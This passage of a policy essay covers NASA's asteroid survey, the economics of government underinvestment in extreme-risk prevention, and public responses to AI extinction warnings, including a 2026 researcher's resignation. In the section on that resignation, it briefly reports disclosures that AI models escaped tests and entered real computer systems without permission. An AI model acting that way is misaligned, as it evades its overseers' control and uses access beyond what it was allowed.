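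NASA had doubled the budget before the hearing began. Early in the year, Pilcher had decided to increase the agency's interest in asteroids, and he had arranged a meeting of experts that happened to fall six days after the false alarm. The alarm and the films may have helped secure the money, but they don't explain why NASA began to reconsider.

The Air Force also made finding asteroids cheaper. It had paid for new detectors to track objects in space, and in early 1998 a telescope in New Mexico began using them to look for asteroids. France reports that astronomers found 40 new kilometer-size asteroids between July 1995 and April 1998, and more than 110 over roughly the next two years.

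### What the searches found

In 2002, Morrison returned to the House subcommittee to report that the survey was more than half finished. He recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that ten years earlier there had been "very little recognition or support outside this committee". By the time of his 2005 article, astronomers had found essentially all the near-Earth asteroids more than five kilometers wide, about the size that might cause extinction. None of them would hit Earth within a century, though a large comet still could. NASA was spending only about $3 million a year on the search, not counting help from the Air Force and volunteers.

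NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 known asteroids more than a kilometer wide and estimates that 50 remain undiscovered, so astronomers have found about 95 percent of them. The total of 924 is less than half the figure of 2,000 that Chapman gave Congress in 1998. The search showed that the danger had been smaller than the campaigners thought.

Attention then moved to asteroids that could destroy a city or a region. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find, by 2020, 90 percent of those more than 140 meters wide. NASA missed the deadline because it lacked telescopes sensitive enough to spot them, according to *Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer* (2025). In February 2026, a NASA official said the agency had located about 40 percent of an estimated 25,000 asteroids of that size, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

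In February 2013, an asteroid only 15 to 20 meters wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, breaking windows, injuring many people and causing a building to collapse. When asked at a House hearing the next month what the country could do about an asteroid heading for New York, the head of NASA, Charles Bolden, answered "Pray" (Courthouse News, *Congress Wrestles With Problems, Costs, of 'City Destroyer' Asteroids*). Chelyabinsk can't explain the search for the largest asteroids, because NASA had already found about 95 percent of them (Physics Today, *NASA administrator and White House science adviser brief Congress*, 2013).

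In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, the moon of an asteroid, at 14,000 miles per hour and changed the moon's path. This showed that deflection is possible, but nobody has a spacecraft ready to deflect an asteroid if one threatens the Earth.

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and at first gave it more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations all but ruled this out. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* credits the scare with reviving public and congressional interest. In May 2025, Representative Valerie Foushee said in her opening statement at a House hearing that the country had had "a taste" of the threat (Foushee 2025). The asteroid was about 60 meters wide, far too small to threaten humanity.

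NASA's spending grew about a hundredfold between 1998 and 2024:

| Year | NASA's yearly spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 1998 | $1.4 million to $1.8 million | Chapman |
| 1998 | $3 million | *Asteroids* |
| 2001 and 2002 | $3.5 million | House hearing, 2002 |
| 2013 | About $20 million | A'Hearn |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NASA budget |

The figure for the House hearing comes from the House Science Committee's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003), and the 2013 figure comes from testimony by the astronomer Michael A'Hearn, *Threats from Space* (2013). The early figures cover only searches, while the later ones also include other work, and none are adjusted for inflation.

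Most of NASA's planetary defense budget now goes to one space telescope, NEO Surveyor, which the agency plans to launch in 2027 to find the smaller asteroids. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defense in 2026, $266.3 million of it for the telescope. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. If the rest of the program got what NASA requested, the total was about $338 million. NASA expected the planetary defense budget to fall to $81 million in 2028, after the launch. AGU (2026), an association of Earth and space scientists, reports that a congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027.

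### What made the difference?

The comet is the explanation best supported by participants' accounts. Chapman thinks the subject "might have languished" without it, and the magazine Astronomy (2025) calls it a wake-up call for Congress and NASA. But NASA still advised against the survey a year later, and did not double its search budget until 1998. The comet's most direct effect was a request from Congress for a new plan, which turned out to be much cheaper.

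If the physical evidence helped make asteroid impact a policy subject, it did so slowly. Congress made its request ten years after the dinosaur paper, and NASA committed itself to the survey eight years after that. Craters and iridium probably convinced scientists that the danger was real, but officials needed more.

Two official reports seem to have helped, even though NASA shelved both. They gave Congress a definite goal and price, and at the 1998 hearing Rohrabacher criticized NASA for spending less than the second report recommended. Someone also had to keep pushing for the work. Chapman says Dawson played a "pivotal role" until Republicans took over the House in 1995, and that losing people like Dawson was one reason Shoemaker's plan stalled.

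There is some evidence that the price mattered. NASA cited its budget when it turned down the $60 million plan, and agreed to the goal once it thought upgrades to existing telescopes would be enough. The danger may also have gained support because astronomers could count asteroids, but this is more of a guess. Morrison points out that average deaths per year mean little to most people, who want to know when and where the next impact will happen. Astronomers can answer that with a survey, because they can find each asteroid and calculate its path decades ahead. Every asteroid they clear removes some of the danger, even if nobody ever builds a way to deflect one. This would appeal to an official who wanted results, but none of the participants says it decided the matter.

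*Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* probably did more for the hearing than for the budget. Chapman wrote in 1998 that the films were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the danger. But novels about impacts in the 1970s and the 1979 film *Meteor* had no obvious effect on policy. The two later films at least didn't discredit the subject, which suggests that looking like science fiction isn't enough to make officials dismiss a danger.

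Asteroid impact became a serious policy subject while people were still joking about it. France was still complaining about the "giggle factor" two years after NASA committed to the survey, and Michalowski five years after. A few members of Congress and a few million dollars were enough to get most of the work done.

Asteroid impact is only one case, and several of the possible causes came together in the 1990s, so nobody can tell which of them the campaign needed to succeed. A better test would compare asteroids with dangers that had good evidence, official reports and popular films but never got funding.

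People who warn about AI lack some of the advantages the astronomers had. By 1990, astronomers broadly agreed on how often large asteroids hit the Earth, whereas published estimates of the risk from AI differ enormously. No survey could find every dangerous AI system decades in advance and show, one by one, that the rest were safe. The asteroid search also threatened little except other astronomers' research grants, because nobody makes money from asteroid impacts, while AI companies could lose a great deal from restrictions on their products. The asteroid case is therefore more encouraging for someone asking a government to pay for research on AI risks than for someone asking it to stop AI development.

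## Why do governments underprepare even when officials accept the risk?

A government can neglect an extreme risk even if every official judges it correctly. Prevention costs money now, most of the people it would save live abroad or in the future, and voters may never learn whether it worked.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Duke University law professor Jonathan Wiener (2016) combines incentives like these with the psychology of rare disasters. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a pasture, because each gains from using more of it while everyone shares the loss. Wiener had already used the phrase in a 2005 review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, where he pointed out that societies often do protect shared resources because people notice a growing shortage in time. Prices rise, and people agree on limits. A rare catastrophe may come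 without warning, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Wiener gives three causes for the neglect of extreme risks. People have no example of such a disaster to recall, which he calls the unavailability heuristic. Their feelings don't keep up with the number of victims, which he calls mass numbing. And people who create or ignore a risk face too little punishment for it, which he calls underdeterrence. Underdeterrence would remain even if everyone had a perfect memory and cared about every death equally.

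Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) describe the problem in deepwater oil drilling, where an accident can cause far more damage than the driller could pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If its owners care only about money, they won't pay more than that to remove the risk. After human extinction, there would be no courts to make anyone pay.

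*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Posner's argument that politicians' limited terms give them "foreshortened political horizons". A president who ignores a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of human extinction for four years has a 99.96 percent chance of leaving office without a catastrophe, and if extinction did occur, no voters would be left to hold the president responsible.

Wiener also thinks that experts worry more than the public about these risks, whereas the public usually worries more than experts about dangers people have experienced. If so, politicians who follow public opinion will do less than experts advise. The surveys give mixed support for Wiener's view, because the public's estimates were either close to the experts' or far below them, depending on how researchers asked the question.

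### Who pays and who benefits?

Protection from extinction is a global public good. A country that stops an engineered plague protects every other country too, whether or not they helped to pay, so each government does better if another one pays. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so if it acts alone, it pays the full cost and about 4 percent of the lives saved are American. For a country of 5 million people, the share would be about 0.06 percent.

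Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* considers, for example, a $1 trillion program that would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. On their most cautious assumptions, the program is worth only $646 billion to Americans, so the United States should not pay for it alone. But it would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average, at $200,000 each, which would be a bargain for a group of countries that shared the cost.

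The problem is worse when protection means giving something up. If several countries are racing to build a dangerous technology, one that pauses bears the whole loss from pausing and may not make anyone much safer. Shulman and Thornley add that whoever most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Even if ten governments estimate the risk separately and are right on average, the one with the lowest estimate may still build the technology, and everyone else will share the consequences.

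Countries do sometimes provide public goods. Wiener's review mentions the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, as a success that the economist Mancur Olson's theory of collective action would not have predicted. The United States also paid for most of the asteroid search without waiting for other countries to contribute.

The public-good problem explains why governments do less than the world needs, but not why a large country would fail to buy protection whose benefits to its own citizens exceed the cost.

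### What do voters reward?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with votes in more than 3,000 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparing for disasters.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there, which works out to roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

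Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented about $7.37 of damage in a single election cycle, and about $15 over all future years. These estimates are rough, with a margin of error for the single cycle of about $1.60 to $13. They are also averages, so the best project the government had not yet funded might have prevented less damage per dollar.

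They also tested why voters responded this way. Preparedness projects won no votes even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so the explanation probably isn't that a later president gets the credit. The form of the spending mattered more. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as compensation for farmers who had lost crops, but not relief that communities shared, such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent extinction, because governments can't compensate people for losses that prevention spared them.

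*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't value prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent said the government should put prevention before relief, and 20 percent said the reverse. Prevention still had more support than relief after people had read arguments for both, and a majority put it first even among Republicans and people with little trust in government. The paper also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were about as likely to pass as other measures.

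Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters would reward preparedness if they knew about it. Television crews film flood rescues, but few film a town's new drainage system. Politicians may also misread the public. In a study that Gilens and colleagues cite, state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

Both findings could be true. People can favor prevention when a researcher describes it to them and still fail to notice it when they vote. Supporting prevention in a survey also takes little commitment, as the contradictory answers Coleman and colleagues got about extinction suggest. For a politician deciding what to fund, it makes little difference whether voters don't care about preparedness or don't know about it, since neither group rewards it. But better publicity could help only if the problem is that voters don't know.

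### When prevention works, nothing happens

Successful prevention can make a danger seem never to have been serious, which people call the preparedness paradox. Before January 1, 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computer systems that stored years as two digits. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the danger had been exaggerated. They had some evidence, because countries that did much less also had few problems. But people would have been tempted to draw the same conclusion even if the repairs had prevented a disaster.

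The better officials are at containing an outbreak before it spreads, the fewer people die and the harder it is to show that the money they spent was necessary.

The paradox is more severe for extinction. If the chance of extinction this century is 1 percent and a program cuts it in half, humanity's chance of surviving the century rises from 99 percent to 99.5 percent. Survival would be almost no evidence that the program had worked, and the managers of a useless program could claim success for decades. Voters therefore have good reason to be wary of officials who take credit for preventing disasters.

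In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) advises regulators to handle most dangers by trying a policy, watching the results and adjusting it. He treats extinction as an exception because extreme risks are too rare to give regulators any experience, and too destructive for anyone to wait for one and learn from it. He thinks the case for acting in advance is strongest for these risks.

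### Discounting the future

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to act in advance. It puts a money value on a policy's costs and benefits. Analysts usually discount later benefits, counting them for less the further away they are. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a loss in 100 years counts for about a nineteenth as much as the same loss today (1.03^100 is 19.2). The deaths of 8.2 billion people in a century would count as much as about 427 million deaths now. At 7 percent, they would count as much as about 9.4 million.

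American agencies have long used both rates. The Biden administration lowered the main rate to 2 percent in 2023, but President Trump ordered a return to the older rules in January 2025.

Analysts discount future benefits partly because money can earn a return. A government that invests $1 billion at 3 percent will have $19 billion in a century, so it should hesitate to spend that $1 billion on something that will save only $10 billion by then. Analysts also discount because people are impatient. Neither reason implies that someone who dies in 2126 loses less than someone who dies today. People in a richer future would probably pay more for their own safety. If the money value of a life grows by 2 percent a year, discounting at 3 percent shrinks the loss by a factor of only about 2.7 over the century, instead of 19.

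Discounting matters much less for a danger that could arrive soon. Even at 7 percent a year, a loss in ten years counts for about half as much as one today. A high discount rate is therefore no reason to ignore a serious risk in the next decade, even though it can defeat an argument that depends on distant generations.

### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that discounting can become almost irrelevant because the expected loss from some dangers has no upper limit. He called this result the dismal theorem. It requires that probability fall only slowly as outcomes get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail, and that the value of an extra dollar rise without limit as people approach having nothing.

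Suppose an extra dollar becomes worth 100 times as much to people each time their income falls tenfold. The chance of the first such fall, a loss of 90 percent, is 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold fall is 50 times less likely than the one before. The value of setting aside a dollar for these disasters is the sum of each chance multiplied by what the dollar would be worth in that case. The amounts to add are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, doubling forever, so the total is infinite. If each further fall were 1,000 times less likely instead of 50, the amounts would be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and the total would be about 0.11.

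Weitzman thought climate change might have a fat tail because scientists have too few observations to know how quickly the chance of warming falls as the warming gets more extreme. Taken literally, his theorem implies that society should spend almost everything it has on protecting itself.

The economist William Nordhaus objected to the assumption that the loss can grow without limit. People accept small risks of death for modest pay, so they evidently don't treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. The economist Robert Pindyck showed that the loss is no longer infinite if there is any upper limit on the value of an extra dollar, and that a thin tail can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat one. Weitzman didn't recommend unlimited spending. He thought the loss must have some limit, but that the right policy might depend heavily on where that limit was, which nobody knows.

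Treating losses as infinite also makes it impossible to choose between dangers. Wiener's review points out that people can imagine more ways for the world to end as they consider lower probabilities. If each of these disasters would be an infinite loss, each deserves the entire budget, and the government faces the same problem as in Pascal's mugging.

### What would the ordinary rules recommend?

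Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government would spend on protection from catastrophe if it valued that protection the way it values safer roads. They don't assume infinite losses, and their main argument leaves out future generations.

The Department of Transportation bases the value it places on preventing a death on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The department's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

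Shulman and Thornley propose programs that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. These include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, research on AI safety, and measures against nuclear war. They assume the programs would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points.

The rest is arithmetic:

- A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill 5/9 of Americans on average, so lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives.
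- At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent would reduce it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think the programs would actually lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. If so, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, using the department's main value for a life and a 3 percent discount rate.

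The calculation depends mostly on the assumption that the programs would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley offer little evidence for this figure beyond saying that it is a low bar. On the cautious assumptions, the programs stop being worth their cost if they lower the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at 1.85 percent per decade, derived mainly from Toby Ord's estimates, so a reduction of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of it. If the true risk were 0.1 percent per decade, the programs would have to remove all of it to achieve the same reduction.

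Their argument about ordinary pandemics is stronger. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the chance is about 1 percent a year. Cutting that chance to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic programs on their list would cost. A government could justify these programs without believing that a disease might kill 5 billion people.

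Governments spend much less than the existing rules recommend, perhaps partly because agencies mainly use cost-benefit analysis to test regulations that somebody has already proposed. Nobody has to calculate the cost of a program that no one has suggested. Wiener mentions a small exception in which the White House budget office, which had traditionally used such analysis to reject expensive regulations, began sending agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to adopt beneficial ones.

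### Can knowing about the risk make people care less?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that accepting the risk of extinction could make people less willing to prevent it, because people who might not live to enjoy a reward have a reason to want it sooner. Having children doesn't remove that reason, since extinction would kill the children too.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it. In their model, M is the chance of extinction in each period and m is a person's chance of dying from anything else. Selfish people multiply the value of the next period by (1 − M)(1 − m). People who care as much about their descendants as about themselves, in a population of constant size, multiply it only by 1 − M, because births make up for ordinary deaths but nothing makes up for extinction. For them, a benefit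 50 years away keeps about 61 percent of its value if M is 1 percent a year, but only 8 percent if M is 5 percent.

This argument is convincing for investments such as schools and sea walls, which are worth less if nobody will be around to use them. But prevention also changes the chance that anyone will be around, and the model doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on it. If M never changes, humanity can expect to last 1/M years. Removing the danger for one year adds exactly one year, whether M is 1 percent or 5 percent. Permanently cutting the risk by a tenth adds about 11 years if M is 1 percent but only about 2 if M is 5 percent, which fits the paradox. But if the danger is temporary and a long, safe future follows, prevention becomes more valuable as the danger grows.

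As an exception, Growiec and Prettner allow that people who believed a measure would work could support it while lowering their estimate of the risk. This exception is large, because anyone who proposes a measure already has to persuade people that it will work.

The impatience caused by extinction risk is also too small to explain much of the present neglect. Models of the whole economy commonly use discount rates of about 5 percent a year, and experiments on individuals find an average of about 33 percent. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction would raise a 5 percent rate to 5.01 percent. Growiec and Prettner themselves say that governments behave as if the risk were roughly zero, in which case the risk can't be making anyone impatient.

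### Laws and risk registers

The U.S. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defense bill. The act requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law, the act covers threats including pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and new technologies.

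The first report was due within a year, and later ones are due every ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *§823 Report required*. The research organization RAND published its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the department in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It found that human activities had been increasing the overall risk, which would probably keep growing over the next decade.

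The Act was still in force in 2026, but the next report isn't due until the 2030s. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes, whose frequency hardly changes, but far too long for AI. The Act also requires officials to study the risks and plan for a catastrophe without giving them a budget to prevent one. FEMA shares this work, and a council reviewing the agency issued its final report in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) mentions workforce constraints in its account of that review.

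Britain publishes a National Risk Register, which ranks emergencies by likelihood and impact. The 2025 edition considers accidents and natural disasters over the next five years, and attacks over the next two. Its lowest likelihood category covers anything below 0.2 percent, and its highest impact category includes any event that kills more than 1,000 people in the country.

These limits make sense for planning ambulances and flood defenses, but they leave out most of what matters about extinction. A 1 in 10,000 annual risk is about 0.05 percent over five years, so it falls in the lowest category along with risks a thousand times smaller. A disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the highest rating for deaths, the same as one that killed everyone in Britain, so even an official who used the register perfectly would be insensitive to scope. In July 2025, the government published a separate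 analysis of long-term risks, which covers slower dangers that fit badly into a five-year register.

A government can list a danger on its risk register and still fail to prepare for it. British officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks for more than a decade before COVID-19. But the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had been ill prepared and had planned for the wrong pandemic, since officials had assumed it would be flu.

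### The case for spending on present needs

Governments also have good reasons to limit what they spend on extreme risks. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* argues that society should reduce catastrophic risks to an efficient level and often shouldn't try to eliminate them. Banning deepwater drilling, for example, would prevent oil spills from deep wells but could cost more than the spills.

Pindyck and the economist Ian Martin showed in 2015 that preventing each of several catastrophes can be worth the cost when considered alone, even if preventing all of them is not. For example, if people would give up a quarter of their income to remove any one of five dangers, removing all five at that price would take more than their entire income.

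Prevention can create new dangers too. Wiener suggests in his review that trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth. A tax on fossil fuels could push countries toward an energy source with a small catastrophic risk. He thinks anyone who takes unlikely disasters seriously should also consider the ones that prevention might cause.

Meeting present needs can also save lives for less money. If the programs that Shulman and Thornley recommend lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about 5 million lives worldwide on average. They would cost $400 billion, or $80,000 a life. Charities that fight malaria can save a life for roughly $5,000, and they can count the mosquito nets they hand out. They couldn't spend $400 billion at that price, but a government that cared equally about everyone alive today should probably fund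 these charities first. The comparison changes if the programs lower the risk by much more than 0.1 points, or if future generations count.

Taxpayers also have a right to object. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave, pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to cover the cost. They expect that voters would soon remove such a government, and they see moral objections to imposing these policies on voters.

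These arguments give little reason to reject the cheapest measures. Ord has recommended raising the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ warfare, to $80 million a year. If the United States paid for all of it, it would cost about 24 cents per American a year.

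## How have warnings of extinction from AI been received?

In 2012, newspapers illustrated a warning about AI with pictures of the Terminator. In September 2026, a researcher resigned with much the same warning. It drew more than 100 million views, and senators on the left and right took up his cause. By then, many Americans were telling pollsters that AI could end humanity, though very few named it among the issues they cared about most.

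Warnings of extinction from AI became more respectable in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. That month, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, which made it hard to claim that no serious expert was worried.

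Many Americans were already worried about extinction from AI in April 2023. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned. Critics objected that earlier questions in the poll had mentioned "profound risks", so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later without that lead-in. Again, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned.

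Other answers in the second poll are a reason to treat that figure with caution. Only 43 percent of respondents were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, fewer than were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, and YouGov concluded that people worry more when a question names a specific cause. AI ranked fifth of nine possible causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change, and a quarter of respondents were concerned about an alien invasion.

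Concern did not climb after the experts' statement. In November 2023, YouGov asked the question again and got 43 percent. A year later, 36 percent of 1,110 adults were concerned about the same possibility, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

### Many believe it and few rank it

Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction makes little difference to how people rank AI as an issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Twenty-seven percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out of their top two.

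About 2 percent of voters both thought extinction from AI likely and put AI among their top two issues. That is roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in 18 of those who did not. These figures are rough because the percentages are rounded, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue. The surveys of extinction from all causes found a similarly weak link between how likely people thought extinction was and how much priority they gave it.

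Voters could name only two issues, so one who can't pay the rent may have left out several things that matter a great deal. Some may have had a distant century in mind. But the 6 percent probably includes people who care about AI because of jobs or data centers, so the share who vote on extinction must be smaller. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. This finding is easier to believe because the group would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

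Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical until voters see effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown little sign of how badly Republicans would be hurt when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with him, worries that only a crisis would change people's priorities. The comparison is uncomfortable because voters could react to the abortion decision after it happened, whereas with extinction they could react only to a smaller disaster that came first.

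People who answer "likely" may also rarely think about the subject unless a pollster raises it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, measures this by asking about 300 Americans at a time to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers without prompting.

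| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

With 300 participants, the last figure could be off by about five points either way, but chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point rise. The Observatory puts little weight on the 34 percent figure because some participants clearly didn't take the questions seriously. Someone could also name AI third while considering everything on their list almost impossible. The series is fairly good evidence that awareness is growing. It rose by 17 points in the three years to December 2025 and by another 10 within the following year.

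### Jacob Coxon's post

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, about a week apart, that AI models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

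On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon objected that the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake.

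Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year, 100 times the 1 in 10,000 risk used earlier as an example. His estimate is a personal judgment and has the usual weaknesses of such estimates.

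Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, in a post that the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. On September 13, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to pace development without halting it.

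More senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days and had reached 169 million by September 13. A view only means that a post appeared on a screen, so these numbers don't measure how many people were persuaded.

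paddo thinks the post spread because people still working at the companies confirmed it. That would explain the contrast with Leike, whose former colleagues mostly kept quiet. But the post spread so quickly that its reach may have drawn out the replies as much as the replies extended its reach.

### The charge that it was marketing

Many people were suspicious of Coxon rather than amused. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that people widely saw Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, as either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". The journalist Kat Tenbarge, in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026), described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. She noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or at most a few months. Skeptics found that The Wall Street Journal had published an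 interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had evidently planned the publicity.

Planned publicity is weak evidence of insincerity, since anyone with an urgent warning would want people to hear it. An advertisement would also be unlikely to accuse the company of irresponsibility or admit that it had no plan for controlling its product. By paddo's account, Coxon left before he had earned any Anthropic shares. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Yudkowsky was publishing papers on the dangers of AI by 2008, when there was nothing to sell.

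The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds an example of a company leader playing down the danger. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed other concerns but not that one, according to *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*. Coxon made the same complaint about executives in general, saying they try to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately".

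Serazio (2026) makes a better version of the charge that these warnings are marketing. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* argues that a warning can be sincere and still help to sell the product, because a technology that could end civilization would seem powerful enough to handle routine tasks such as answering email. This is probably right about some investors, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true, just as a drug's fatal side effect is no less real if disclosing it also suggests that the drug is strong.

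People who suspect that a warning of extinction from AI is an advertisement can dismiss it without examining the evidence, just as people can when they ridicule it as a film plot.

### Polls after the post

A week after Coxon resigned, the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. About half thought AI leaders who warned of extinction genuinely believed it, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). If Serazio is right, the question made people choose between two answers that could both be true.

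In the same poll, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, with 17 percent describing it as "almost certain", 20 percent as significant and 26 percent as moderate. Many of the 17 percent were probably expressing alarm, since their answer, taken literally, would make one American in six far more pessimistic than Hubinger. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

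The questions behind that 73 percent and the 46 percent from 2023 were different, so the two figures don't show that fear has risen sharply.

| Date | Poll | What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov, two polls | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | MarketingProfs | Much the same | 36% |
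| Early 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
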